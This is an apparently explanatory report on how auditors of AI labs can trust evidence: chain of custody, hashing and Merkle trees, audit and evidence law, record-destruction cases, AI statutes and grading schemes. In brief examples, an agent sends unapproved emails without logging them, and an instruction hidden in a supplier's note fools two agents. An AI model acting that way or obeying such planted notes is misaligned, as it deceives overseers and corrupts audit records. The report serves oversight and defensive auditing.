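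Most of these third parties have promised their customers confidentiality, so the lab would have to consent in advance, preferably in the audit contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest of their AI Assurance Levels, which they call the peak of current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI. The next level depends less on the company's own statements, and confirmations would be a cheap way to move towards it. If a lab refuses consent, the auditor can follow ISA 505, which already requires financial auditors to ask for the reason, test whether it is valid, and treat an unreasonable refusal as a sign of higher risk.

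## Chain of custody from the audited system to the auditor

An AI auditor has to work from the company's own files when no third party can confirm a fact directly. Someone has to find, copy and send each file, and a mistake or a dishonest employee can alter, truncate or replace it along the way. The chain of custody is the documented history of who held a record and what they did to it, from its creation to its use.

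### One evaluation log in seven steps

Suppose an AI lab gave its model 1,000 harmful requests on 14 September and tells its auditor that the model refused 98% of them. The lab's evidence is a log on its evaluation server.

ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard from 2012 on handling digital evidence, covers the first part of the log's journey: identifying, collecting, copying and preserving it. The custody record gives each item a unique identifier and lists who had access to it, when, where and why. If someone could not avoid changing the item, the record names that person and gives the reason. A companion standard covers analysis. For the lab's log, the whole route might look like this:

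| Step | Who writes down what | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | The auditor notes the run, the model version, the machine that wrote the log, and where other copies are | The lab can offer the log of another run or model |
| Extract | Whoever runs the export notes the exact query, the software, the time and the number of entries | Nobody can tell what the query left out |
| Hash | The auditor and the lab each compute the file's hash at once and sign a note of it | If the file changes later, each side can blame the other |
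| Transfer | The sender and the recipient note the time, the method and the hash on arrival | A damaged or swapped file passes for the original |
| Store | The auditor's staff log everyone who opens the file, and why | The lab can say that the auditor altered it |
| Analyse | The analyst works on a copy and keeps the scripts and a list of every entry left out | Nobody can reproduce the 98% |
| Cite | The report's author gives the file's hash and the entry numbers behind each finding | Readers can't trace the finding to its evidence |

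A hash can't reveal changes made before it was computed, so if the auditor hashes the log on 1 October, an edit from 20 September will go unnoticed. The hash should travel by a different route from the file, so that someone who intercepts the file can't replace both.

The auditor is responsible for storing this log securely, and a leak could do harm because the log contains some of the answers the model should have refused to give. The evaluator METR had an accountant examine its controls for its *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls, so it doesn't show that they worked over a period.

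A gap in the chain of custody does not prove tampering. American courts often admit evidence despite such a gap and let the jury decide how much weight to give it, and an auditor can weigh records the same way. If a log spent a weekend on an engineer's laptop but its hash on Monday matches the one from Friday, the gap is no reason to trust the log less.

### Before the auditor arrived

A log may sit on the lab's server for months before the auditor asks for it. Drug regulators have rules for this period because they approve medicines largely based on the manufacturers' own laboratory records. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original (or a true copy) and accurate, abbreviated as ALCOA.

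*Attributable* means that the record identifies who or what did the work. A log entry from an account shared by 40 engineers is not attributable. *Contemporaneous* means that a person or instrument made the record when the work happened. *Original* means that the record is the first capture of the data, with the information needed to interpret it. The FDA does not accept a printed chart in place of an electronic record that a reviewer could reprocess.

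Ranbaxy, an Indian drug maker, broke the rule on contemporaneous records. Manufacturers test stored samples at set intervals, such as three, six and nine months, to find out how long a medicine lasts. Ranbaxy carried out some of these tests weeks or months after the dates it reported to the FDA, and did several on the same day or within a few days of each other. It had kept many of the samples in an undisclosed refrigerator, where they would decay more slowly. In 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges, including making false statements to the FDA, and the company agreed to pay $500 million to settle the criminal and civil cases.

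The test results could have been real and still misled the FDA, because the dates were part of the evidence. A lab would mislead an auditor in much the same way if it tested a model a month after release and dated the tests to the week before release. An auditor can guard against this by asking for a timestamp issued by an outside party on the day of the test.

### Testing what the company hands over

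Financial auditors have detailed rules for the extraction step. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, requires an auditor who relies on information produced by the company to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the controls over them. The auditor must also consider whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

Much of this work consists of reading the query. The accounting firm Keiter points out in *SOC 2 Challenges* that a spreadsheet does not show what instructions produced it. If the audit covers January to December and the company's report stops on 31 October, two months are missing, but nothing in the remaining rows looks wrong. Keiter suggests screenshots of the query's settings as one form of evidence. For the evaluation log, the auditor should look for filters such as "status = completed", which would drop every request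 on which the software crashed. The number of entries should also match a source outside the log, such as the list of requests that the lab loaded for the run.

Auditors can also run the extraction themselves. AS 1105 treats evidence the auditor obtains directly as generally more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and original documents as more reliable than copies. But a read-only account shows only what its permissions allow, and the lab's administrator sets those permissions. The auditor should therefore ask for them in writing and compare the number of visible entries with the server's total.

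A newer paragraph of AS 1105, .10A, covers electronic information that the company received from someone else and passed on to the auditor. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, then test either whether the company changed it or the controls that should prevent changes. The rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

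The PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025) describes a company that receives a daily list of customer payments from its bank and converts it for its accounting software. Because the conversion could alter the data, the auditor compares some of the payments with bank statements already found to be reliable. When an operator forwards its call records from a model provider, an AI auditor could likewise check a sample against the provider's website.

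The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) lets auditors skip the required separate test if they conclude that there is no more than a remote possibility of a change that would make the information unreliable. This exception is sensible for hundreds of small invoices from unrelated suppliers, but it would be a poor reason to accept the only log of a dangerous-capability test unchecked.

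Even experienced auditors often neglect this work. In both its 2021 and 2022 cycles, the PCAOB found insufficient testing of company-produced or external information in about 17% of the audits it inspected. It tends to inspect riskier audits, so the share across all audits may be lower. AI auditing has no equivalent inspections, and nobody knows how often its auditors check a query.

### A correct hash of part of a log

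A record can pass every check on its hash, signature and custody and still contain only part of the original. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) reports a verification infrastructure provider's measurements of its own system, which had read and hashed pages at 3,413 public addresses. The provider had to exclude 82 addresses because the system might have read only part of their pages.

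At 74 of the 82 addresses, the reading was exactly 8,388,608 bytes (8 MiB) long, the most the software would read, so those pages had almost certainly been cut off. The other eight were compressed pages that the software had cut off at the same limit, and their readings were longer only because they had been unpacked. Each hash matched what the software had read, so signing it or lodging it with a witness would not have revealed that the pages were incomplete.

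The exclusions come to 2.4% of the addresses. They show how easily records can be cut short without any dishonesty, but not how often this happens to AI logs, because they concern public web pages and rely on the provider's own account. If each of the lab's 1,000 transcripts takes 12,000 bytes, an export with the same limit would stop after 699 complete transcripts. If the hardest requests came last, the export would make the refusal rate look better than it was.

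Ghanem and Al-Bander's remedy is to attach a stated scope to every record that supports a conclusion. For the evaluation log, it might read:

- *Did the reading finish?* Yes, the export ended normally after entry 1,000.
- *What population does it come from?* All requests in the run of 14 September, on the model version released to customers.
- *What is excluded, and why?* The text of 50 entries, because they contain working attack code.

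If a record has no stated scope, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part the software read. Ghanem and Al-Bander also want audit reports to give the share of important records with a stated scope.

The lab could lie in such a statement, but it is specific enough for an auditor to check by starting from the stated population and working out the exclusions again. The auditor needs to reach the data by a different route, because reading it again through the same software would stop at the same limit.

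### Withholding entries

The lab has a good reason to withhold those 50 entries. Companies also withhold material to protect trade secrets, as Anthropic did with evidence in METR's November 2026 assessment. If the log is stored in a Merkle tree, whose root hash depends on every entry, the lab can withhold some entries and still prove that it has not changed the rest.

If a witness already holds the root hash of an eight-entry log, the lab can withhold entry 6 and still let the auditor check the rest. The lab gives the auditor the other seven entries and the hash of entry 6. The auditor hashes the seven entries, puts the supplied hash in sixth place, and repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one is left. If that hash matches the witness's root, the seven entries are unchanged, and the lab can't later produce a different entry 6 without a mismatch. As with hashed personal data, the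 lab should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, so that nobody can identify the hidden entry by hashing guesses.

The auditor can't tell from the match what entry 6 contains or whether the lab's reason for hiding it is genuine. With the 1,000 requests, the auditor can at least calculate how much the hidden entries could change the refusal rate. Suppose the 950 visible entries include 931 refusals, which is 98%. If the model refused none of the 50 hidden requests, the true rate is 93.1%, and if it refused all of them, the rate is 98.1%. If the lab chose which entries to hide, the true rate could be anywhere in that range.

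The lab can narrow the range by hashing the request, the answer and the verdict in each entry separately, then disclosing all 1,000 verdicts and withholding only the dangerous text. The auditor still can't tell whether a hidden answer deserved the verdict "refused", so somebody has to read a sample of them. The auditor could pick 20 of the 50 hidden answers at random and read them on the lab's premises, after checking that their hashes match the tree. If five of the 50 verdicts were wrong, the sample would have a 93% chance of including at least one.

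### When the log reaches a court

Most audits never reach a court, but a regulator's fine or a customer's lawsuit could depend on the lab's log. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering a record needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what that side says it is. A witness who knows the record can usually provide that evidence.

Since 2017, two parts of Rule 902 have let a written certificate replace that witness. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies that a record came from an electronic system that produces accurate results. For the evaluation log, that person would probably be one of the lab's engineers. Rule 902(14) covers copied data, and the certificate usually states that the copy's hash matches the original's. The auditor's technician could sign it, using the notes from the hashing step.

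Neither certificate shows whether the log is accurate. A 902(13) certificate establishes authenticity but does not assure reliability, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules.

The committee has drafted two further rules in response to AI, and neither is in force. Proposed Rule 707 would apply when a party offers, without an expert witness, AI output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The rule could affect the evaluation log if another AI model decided which answers were refusals. In May 2026 the committee held back the version it had published for comment and prepared a stricter one that would ordinarily require the party to call an expert to explain how the AI reached its output reliably. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version is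 more than three years from taking effect.

The other draft, Rule 901(c), concerns evidence that generative AI may have fabricated, including text. A party that calls an item fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering it would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic, and testimony from a knowledgeable witness would not ordinarily be enough.

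The committee has hesitated because it has found few cases. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which only 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded reported a challenge to a recording or photograph as a deepfake. The survey could not count fakes that nobody noticed. Brinsa also describes a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recording led to an indictment, though nobody has established that AI made the recording. *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) summarises a more basic objection, that the existing rules assume people can tell genuine media from synthetic media.

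At the committee's 15 October meeting, an OpenAI lawyer predicted that no scientific method would be able to detect AI-made images. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are nevertheless moving towards shelving the AI rules, amid concerns about how to define AI and the burden on lawyers.

Guidance for Canadian judges relies on existing law, including chain of custody. According to *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026), the guidance warns against accepting a claim that evidence is fake merely because the technology to fake it exists. Without that caution, a company could dismiss an embarrassing log as an AI forgery.

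Custody notes would help an auditor answer such a claim. The American committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of facts that could justify an inquiry under Rule 901(c), including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file, and custody gaps that gave someone a chance to tamper. But the draft covers only fabrication by generative AI, so the old, lower standard would still apply if an engineer had edited the lab's log by hand.

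## Laws against destroying and falsifying records

An engineer who edits or deletes a lab's log may be committing a crime, depending on when and why they do it. Much of the current American law on this dates from the 2001 collapse of the energy company Enron. Enron's auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, shredded many of its own papers about Enron.

### Andersen and Enron

Andersen's retention policy told staff to keep only the information that supported their audit work. It also banned them from destroying anything related once somebody had threatened a lawsuit or an official investigation was likely. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) gives the sequence of events in 2001:

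- *August:* Enron's chief executive resigned. Sherron Watkins, a senior accountant at Enron, warned the new chief executive and two Andersen partners, David Duncan and Michael Odom, of trouble ahead.
- *9 October:* Andersen's in-house lawyer, Nancy Temple, noted that an SEC investigation was "highly probable".
- *10 October:* Odom told 89 employees that if they destroyed a file under the policy and a lawsuit arrived the next day, "that's great".
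- *12 October:* Temple suggested that Odom remind the Enron team of the policy.
- *19 October:* Enron forwarded Andersen a letter in which the SEC asked Enron for documents.
- *23 October:* Duncan handed out the policy and told the whole team to comply. Staff then destroyed large numbers of paper and electronic documents.
- *8 November:* The SEC served Andersen with a subpoena. The next day, Duncan's secretary emailed the team: "No more shredding."

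In all these instructions, managers told staff only to follow a policy, so prosecutors had to show that the managers had a corrupt purpose. They charged Andersen in March 2002 under section 1512(b) of the federal criminal code, which makes it a crime to "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuade someone to withhold documents from an official proceeding. The jury deadlocked after seven days, deliberated for three more, and convicted the firm in June. Clients had been leaving since the indictment, and Andersen stopped auditing listed companies at the end of August.

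In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because the trial judge had misdescribed the crime to the jury. The judge told jurors that they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed it was acting lawfully. At the prosecutors' request, the judge also removed "dishonestly" from the usual definition of "corruptly" and added "impede", so anyone who innocently hindered the government could have been guilty. The jury also did not have to find that Andersen had any particular proceeding in mind.

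The ruling did not clear Andersen, and a properly instructed jury might well have convicted it. Temple's note of 9 October is strong evidence that the firm expected an investigation, and its policy required it to stop destroying documents once it expected one. On 31 October, Duncan began destroying a document marked "smoking gun" in front of one of Andersen's investigators. But the Justice Department did not retry the firm, which by then had almost no business left.

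The Supreme Court accepted that companies commonly adopt retention policies partly to keep information from the government, and that managers may normally tell staff to follow them. An AI company can therefore ordinarily delete its agents' logs every 30 days, but this may become a crime if the company does it to get rid of evidence when it expects a regulator to investigate.

### What Congress changed, and what the courts narrowed

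Congress did not wait for the appeal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 added several crimes to the federal code:

| Section | Who commits the crime | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1519 | Anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or falsifies a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation or other federal matter | 20 years |
| 1512(c)(1) | Anyone who corruptly destroys or alters a record to keep it out of an official proceeding | 20 years |
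| 1520 | An accountant who knowingly and wilfully fails to keep the papers from a listed company's audit for five years | 10 years |

Section 1519 filled a gap in the old section 1512(b), which covered people who persuaded others to shred records but not people who did the shredding themselves (SEC Actions, *SOX, the Destruction of Evidence And Dr. Seuss*). The new section also applies to acts done "in relation to or contemplation of" a federal matter, so no investigation needs to have started (quoted in Language Log, *SCOTUS*, 2015). It also covers false entries, such as an invented safety approval, as well as the deletion of an incident report.

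The SEC later extended the five-year retention period in section 1520 to seven years. Its rule covers documents that contradict the auditor's final conclusions as well as those that support them. AI auditors have no matching federal duty, so an evaluator could throw away a transcript that undermines its own report.

The Supreme Court has since limited two of these provisions. John Yates, a commercial fisherman, was accused of having undersized fish thrown overboard after an inspector measured them, and prosecutors charged him under section 1519, arguing that a fish is a "tangible object". According to SCOTUSblog's *Yates v. United States*, the court ruled 5–4 in 2015 that the phrase covers only objects used to record or preserve information. Section 1519 clearly still covers log files and hard drives.

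*Fischer v. United States* (2024) concerned the second half of section 1512(c), which punishes anyone who "otherwise obstructs" an official proceeding. Prosecutors had used it in at least 355 cases about the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. According to *Supreme Court Rules in Fischer v. U.S* (Pompilio, 2024), the court held 6–3 that prosecutors must show that the defendant damaged, or tried to damage, the availability or integrity of records, objects or other things used in the proceeding. The decision makes little difference to someone who tampers with logs, because such tampering is close to what Congress had in mind.

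A bigger limit for AI audits is that section 1519 protects only federal matters. A company that gives a false log to a private auditor it voluntarily hired doesn't commit this crime unless it also means to obstruct a federal matter, such as an expected investigation. Financial auditors are better protected because an SEC rule forbids a listed company's directors and officers from misleading them.

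### The duty to preserve evidence in a lawsuit

A court can also penalize a company in a civil case for spoliation, the destruction or alteration of evidence the company had a duty to keep, or the failure to keep it. In American federal courts, the duty begins when the company reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be months before anyone files one. The company must then issue a litigation hold, an instruction to keep relevant material and suspend routine deletion.

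Since 2015, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has set out what a judge can do about lost electronic records:

1. The judge asks whether the company had a duty to keep the records and lost them because it failed to take reasonable steps. If it took reasonable steps, the rule allows no penalty.
2. The judge asks whether other evidence can restore or replace them. If it can, the rule again allows no penalty.
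3. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to cure the harm, but nothing stronger than necessary.
4. If the company intended to deprive the other side of the records, the judge can presume that they were unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the whole case against the company.

The fourth step requires intent because negligence is common and the consequences can be too severe for it. But intent is hard to prove when the best evidence of it may have been in the missing records.

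Google's internal chats tested the rule. One-to-one messages disappeared after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history setting on. When Google put staff under litigation holds, it left them to decide which chats were relevant and to change the setting themselves. Three federal judges considered this practice:

| Case | The judge's view of the lost chats | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Epic Games, on Google's app store | James Donato found in 2023 that Google intended to deprive its opponents of the evidence | The jury heard that it could assume the chats were unfavourable, and Epic won |
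| US government, on search | Amit Mehta criticised Google in 2024 for the lengths it went to in avoiding a paper trail | No sanction, but Google lost on other evidence |
| US government, on advertising technology | Leonie Brinkema wrote in 2025 that the conduct might well deserve sanctions | No sanction, but Google lost most of the case on other evidence |

The decisions conflict less than they seem to. Epic's case went to a jury, which needed to know how to treat the missing messages. Mehta and Brinkema decided their cases without juries, and neither needed to assume anything about the lost messages to rule against Google. Still, a company that reads the three outcomes together could conclude that deleting chats often goes unpunished, since Google faced an added penalty for it in only one case.

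An AI company's legal hold has to cover software settings as well as people. If the software deletes an agent's working notes after a day by default, an email asking engineers to keep relevant files will not preserve those notes.

### ChatGPT logs: preservation against privacy

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers followed. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days after a user deleted them.

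In January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge supervising the exchange of evidence, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set deleted chats aside or anonymise them. OpenAI did not commit to either. On 13 May, she ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025).

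OpenAI objected in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the order broke its privacy commitments to people who had nothing to do with the case. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions and many business customers' requests, but not ChatGPT Enterprise. It had no effect on customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stored their prompts and answers. An auditor would face the same limit, because a legal hold can only preserve records that exist.

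Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports his reasoning that some users may delete chats because they used them to infringe copyright. If 10 of 1,000 chats reproduce an article, and users delete 60% of those but only 20% of the rest, then 4 of the remaining 796 chats reproduce an article. The rate in the surviving logs is about 0.5%, half the true rate of 1%. Sampling more of the surviving logs would not correct this error.

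That is a good reason to keep some deleted chats, but not necessarily all of them. If the true rate among deleted chats was about 1%, a random sample of 38,000 would usually measure it to within a tenth of a percentage point. But a sample would not have found every copied article, and the publishers may have wanted to find them all to claim damages.

The two sides ended the dispute by agreement. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the general duty to keep new logs on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It had to keep new logs only from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the publishers had named. The ordinary duties under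 Rule 37(e) continued.

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that it deleted or compressed billions of conversations, went on deleting after the May 2025 order, and replaced millions of the logs they had requested for a sample of 20 million. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from using the sample and to instruct the jury that the logs showed, or would have shown, substantial copying. To get the harshest of these remedies under Rule 37(e), they would have to prove intent. Wang responded by asking for a briefing schedule, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models.

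### Duties on AI companies now

Few laws specify which records AI companies must keep, while more punish false statements. Besides the EU AI Act, the main examples are *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act, as amended by *Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The two state laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| Law | Duty | Largest fine | Applies from |
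|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Keep logs for at least six months and technical documentation for ten years | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU AI Act, replies to authorities and certifiers | Don't give incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Don't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
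| New York, RAISE Act | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

For large companies, the EU's limit is the higher of the two figures. Under the EU's retention periods, the documentation will outlast the logs by more than nine years. An auditor who investigates an old incident may therefore find only the documentation, which is weaker evidence because it is mostly the company's own summary.

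Of these rules, the EU's ban on misleading information comes closest to a law against deceiving an AI auditor, because it covers replies to "notified bodies", the organisations that certify some high-risk products before sale. The American bans don't mention auditors, but they aren't limited to published statements, so they arguably cover a false answer to an auditor's question about catastrophic risk.

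Both state laws ban false statements by any developer of a frontier AI model, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. They fine only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that redacts a published safety document must keep the full version for five years, but the laws do not clearly list losing it as a violation that can be fined. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge both laws.

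Companies that sell to the US government face a stronger law. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties. The Justice Department applies it to companies that misstate their cybersecurity, and SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny* notes that a supplier can be liable for a false assurance even if nobody breaks in.

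Data Protection Report's *The DOJ’s Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative Lives On* (2026) counts nine such settlements, worth $52 million, in the fiscal year to September 2025. The cases now reach small firms. In December 2025, early in fiscal 2026, the machine-parts supplier Swiss Automation agreed to pay $421,234 for failing to protect technical drawings, according to JD Supra's *The DOJ’s Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples*. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) puts all settlements and judgments under the Act at more than $1.8 billion for the first half of 2026. An AI company that shows a federal customer security policies it never implemented would run the same risk.

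### Do penalties deter if detection is unlikely?

A company that considered only money would compare its gain from falsifying a record with the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose that hiding a failed safety test lets a lab release a model a month early, which is worth $20 million. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected cost of a $1 million fine, California's maximum for a single violation, is $50,000. The fine would have to be $400 million to cancel the gain. Even if detection were certain, the $1 million fine would not deter this lab.

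Real companies also fear losing customers, and their employees fear prison. Andersen's clients left before any court had convicted it. But the threat of long prison sentences has not prevented every cover-up. Volkswagen employees deleted thousands of files in 2015, 13 years after section 1519 took effect. We can't tell from such cases how many people the law deterred, because decisions not to destroy records go unreported. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, which suggests that lawmakers would gain more by improving detection than by raising fines.

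Insiders often help expose fraud. In a 2024 survey of 1,921 workplace frauds, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that tips exposed 43% of them, compared with 14% for internal audits and 3% for external ones. Employees supplied just over half of the tips. The False Claims Act rewards whistleblowers, who can sue on the government's behalf and usually receive 15–30% of the money recovered. They filed a record 1,297 suits in fiscal 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026).

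SB 53 offers no reward, but it forbids developers to punish or silence certain employees who report a violation of its rules or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send the reporter monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter, leaving out any director whom a report accuses. Leaving out accused directors addresses what went wrong at Sapa, where an employee took altered test forms to a supervisor who was also altering results.

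The protection has two gaps that matter for audits. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover an engineer who maintains the logging system, although California's general whistleblower law still applies. It also covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so it would not protect an employee who tells an outside auditor that a log is false.

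The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York rely on the state's general labour law. In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026.

An AI auditor can close part of the gap by contract. The company could waive any confidentiality agreement that would stop people from speaking to the auditor, and promise not to punish anyone who does. The auditor could give staff a contact address that the company doesn't control. The auditor must then act on what it hears. Watkins warned two Andersen partners about Enron in August 2001, and by late October one of them was shredding documents.

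## Grading how far audit evidence can be trusted

An auditor who finds no fraud may have used methods that could not have detected it. In Zhao's email case, an auditor who read only the agent's log could truthfully report "no evidence of unapproved emails", no matter how many the agent had sent without logging them. The audit report should say that the auditor read only the log, so that readers know to ask about the gateway.

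Financial reviewers partly deal with this by stating whether their review gives "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Two 2026 proposals would give AI audits similar terms, one set for the audit as a whole and one for the evidence behind it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) largely by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Access and methods | Estimated cost | Expected readiness |
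|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Most of what the company says | Several versions of one system for a few weeks or months, plus written statements; the auditor runs its own tests for dangerous abilities | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | That samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Some access to model internals for months, with samples of logs, compute records and interviews; the auditor repeats some of the company's tests | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
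| AAL-3, high | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Full access for several years, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or break well-studied cryptography | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation, and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

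The costs are rough guesses. The dates are forecasts from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assumed large investments would begin soon.

AAL-1 and AAL-2 are not designed to find fraud. An AAL-1 audit can find a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, or an obvious conflict between a company's policies and its documents. An AAL-2 audit can also find negligence and cherry-picked test results, but would probably miss a hidden training run or a long-running cover-up.

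AAL-3 should expose most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs if compute use is recorded well enough. A company could still defeat it by compromising the monitoring equipment or colluding with outsiders. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical reader would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

AAL-4 assumes that a well-funded company is trying to deceive its auditors. The auditors would destructively test samples of its hardware for tampering, offer bounties to staff who report computing that is unaccounted for, and attack their own verification tools. The physical checks are essential because someone with access to a machine may be able to forge its attestations. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to verifying an arms-control treaty and think governments would probably have to take part.

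### Four grades of evidence

An assurance level describes a whole audit, which may rest on both strong and weak records. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade each record by who could have falsified it without being detected.

| Grade | Kind of record | Who could still falsify it undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent, operator, host or provider |
| 1 | A log that the provider controls | The operator, host or provider |
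| 2 | A signed log with checkpoints held by an outside witness | A provider that invents an entry before committing it to the log |
| 3 | A record made in attested execution, or backed by a proof of inference | Someone who has compromised the enclave or the keys behind its attestation |

Their example is an agent that compares purchase orders with invoices and delivery receipts, and flags any that don't match. Suppose the agent flags a suspicious invoice and an operator later deletes the warning from the log. An auditor with the agent's monthly summary or the provider's ordinary log cannot reliably detect the deletion. With a grade 2 log, the altered version no longer matches the hash the witness holds. Grade 3 is necessary if the provider might have made up the entry.

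The evidence for a conclusion gets the grade of the weakest record the conclusion depends on, which Ghanem and Al-Bander call a "load-bearing" record. Suppose an auditor concludes that the agent approved no duplicate invoices in March. The conclusion rests on an attested log of approvals (grade 3), a witnessed log of warnings (grade 2), and the agent's explanation of why it withdrew one warning (grade 0). The evidence gets a 0, but the auditor could raise it to 2 by excluding the invoice with the withdrawn warning from the conclusion and saying so.

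This rule prevents an auditor from using a few impressive signatures to make up for a weak record. An auditor could still avoid the rule by deciding that a conclusion didn't depend on the weak record, so the audit report should list the records that each conclusion depends on.

The published procedure seems to undervalue evidence from third parties. Read literally, it gives a supplier's unsigned record of an order grade 0, because the record is neither a provider log nor signed and witnessed. But neither the agent nor its operator can alter the supplier's records, so a record that the auditor gets directly from the supplier deserves a better grade. Ghanem and Al-Bander also require a stated scope, because a high grade doesn't mean that a record is complete.

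### Can one number grade an audit?

Ghanem and Al-Bander add two more scales from 0 to 3. One measures the auditor's independence from the people being audited. The other gives higher scores when the auditor's tools share fewer components, such as the underlying model, with the audited system. An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores.

| Audit of the procurement agent | Auditor's independence | Separate technology | Evidence | Overall |
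|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports on itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An internal team uses a second agent from the same model family, with provider logs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| An outside firm uses another vendor's model and fixed matching rules, with attested records | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The internal audit scores 0 for technology because the two agents are likely to make the same mistakes. If an instruction that a supplier hid in a note fools the first agent, it will probably fool the second.

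The paper calculates that this internal audit would find and report only 5.9% of certain faults the first agent had missed. It assumes the first agent misses 10 faults in every 100, and that nine of those ten come from blind spots the second agent shares. The second agent then catches 9.9% of the missed faults. The paper also assumes the internal team reports 60% of what the second agent catches, which gives the 5.9%.

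These percentages come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of real audits. With other plausible values, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against quoting their figures as expected detection rates. The finding that this audit never detects an operator's deletion is more robust, because it depends only on the lack of tamper-evident logs.

A more basic objection is that the three scales can't be compared. The numbers on each scale only show order, so a 2 for independence may not be worth as much as a 2 for evidence. If someone adds a step to the independence scale between an internal team and an outside firm, the outside firm moves from 2 to 3. The overall grade of its audit also rises from 2 to 3, although the audit hasn't changed.

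The objection is right about the overall grade. In the paper's model, an internal team with separate technology and attested records gets an overall grade of 1 and finds and reports 51.6% of faults of the type it handles worst. A regulator-appointed auditor with equally separate technology but only provider logs also gets a 1 but finds none of the faults that can only be detected with tamper-evident records. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge the problem and require auditors to publish all three scores.

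But the objection doesn't affect the rule about the weakest record, which compares records on a single scale. Each evidence grade exposes every kind of tampering that the grade below does, plus at least one more. So an auditor could drop the overall grade and keep the evidence grade.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

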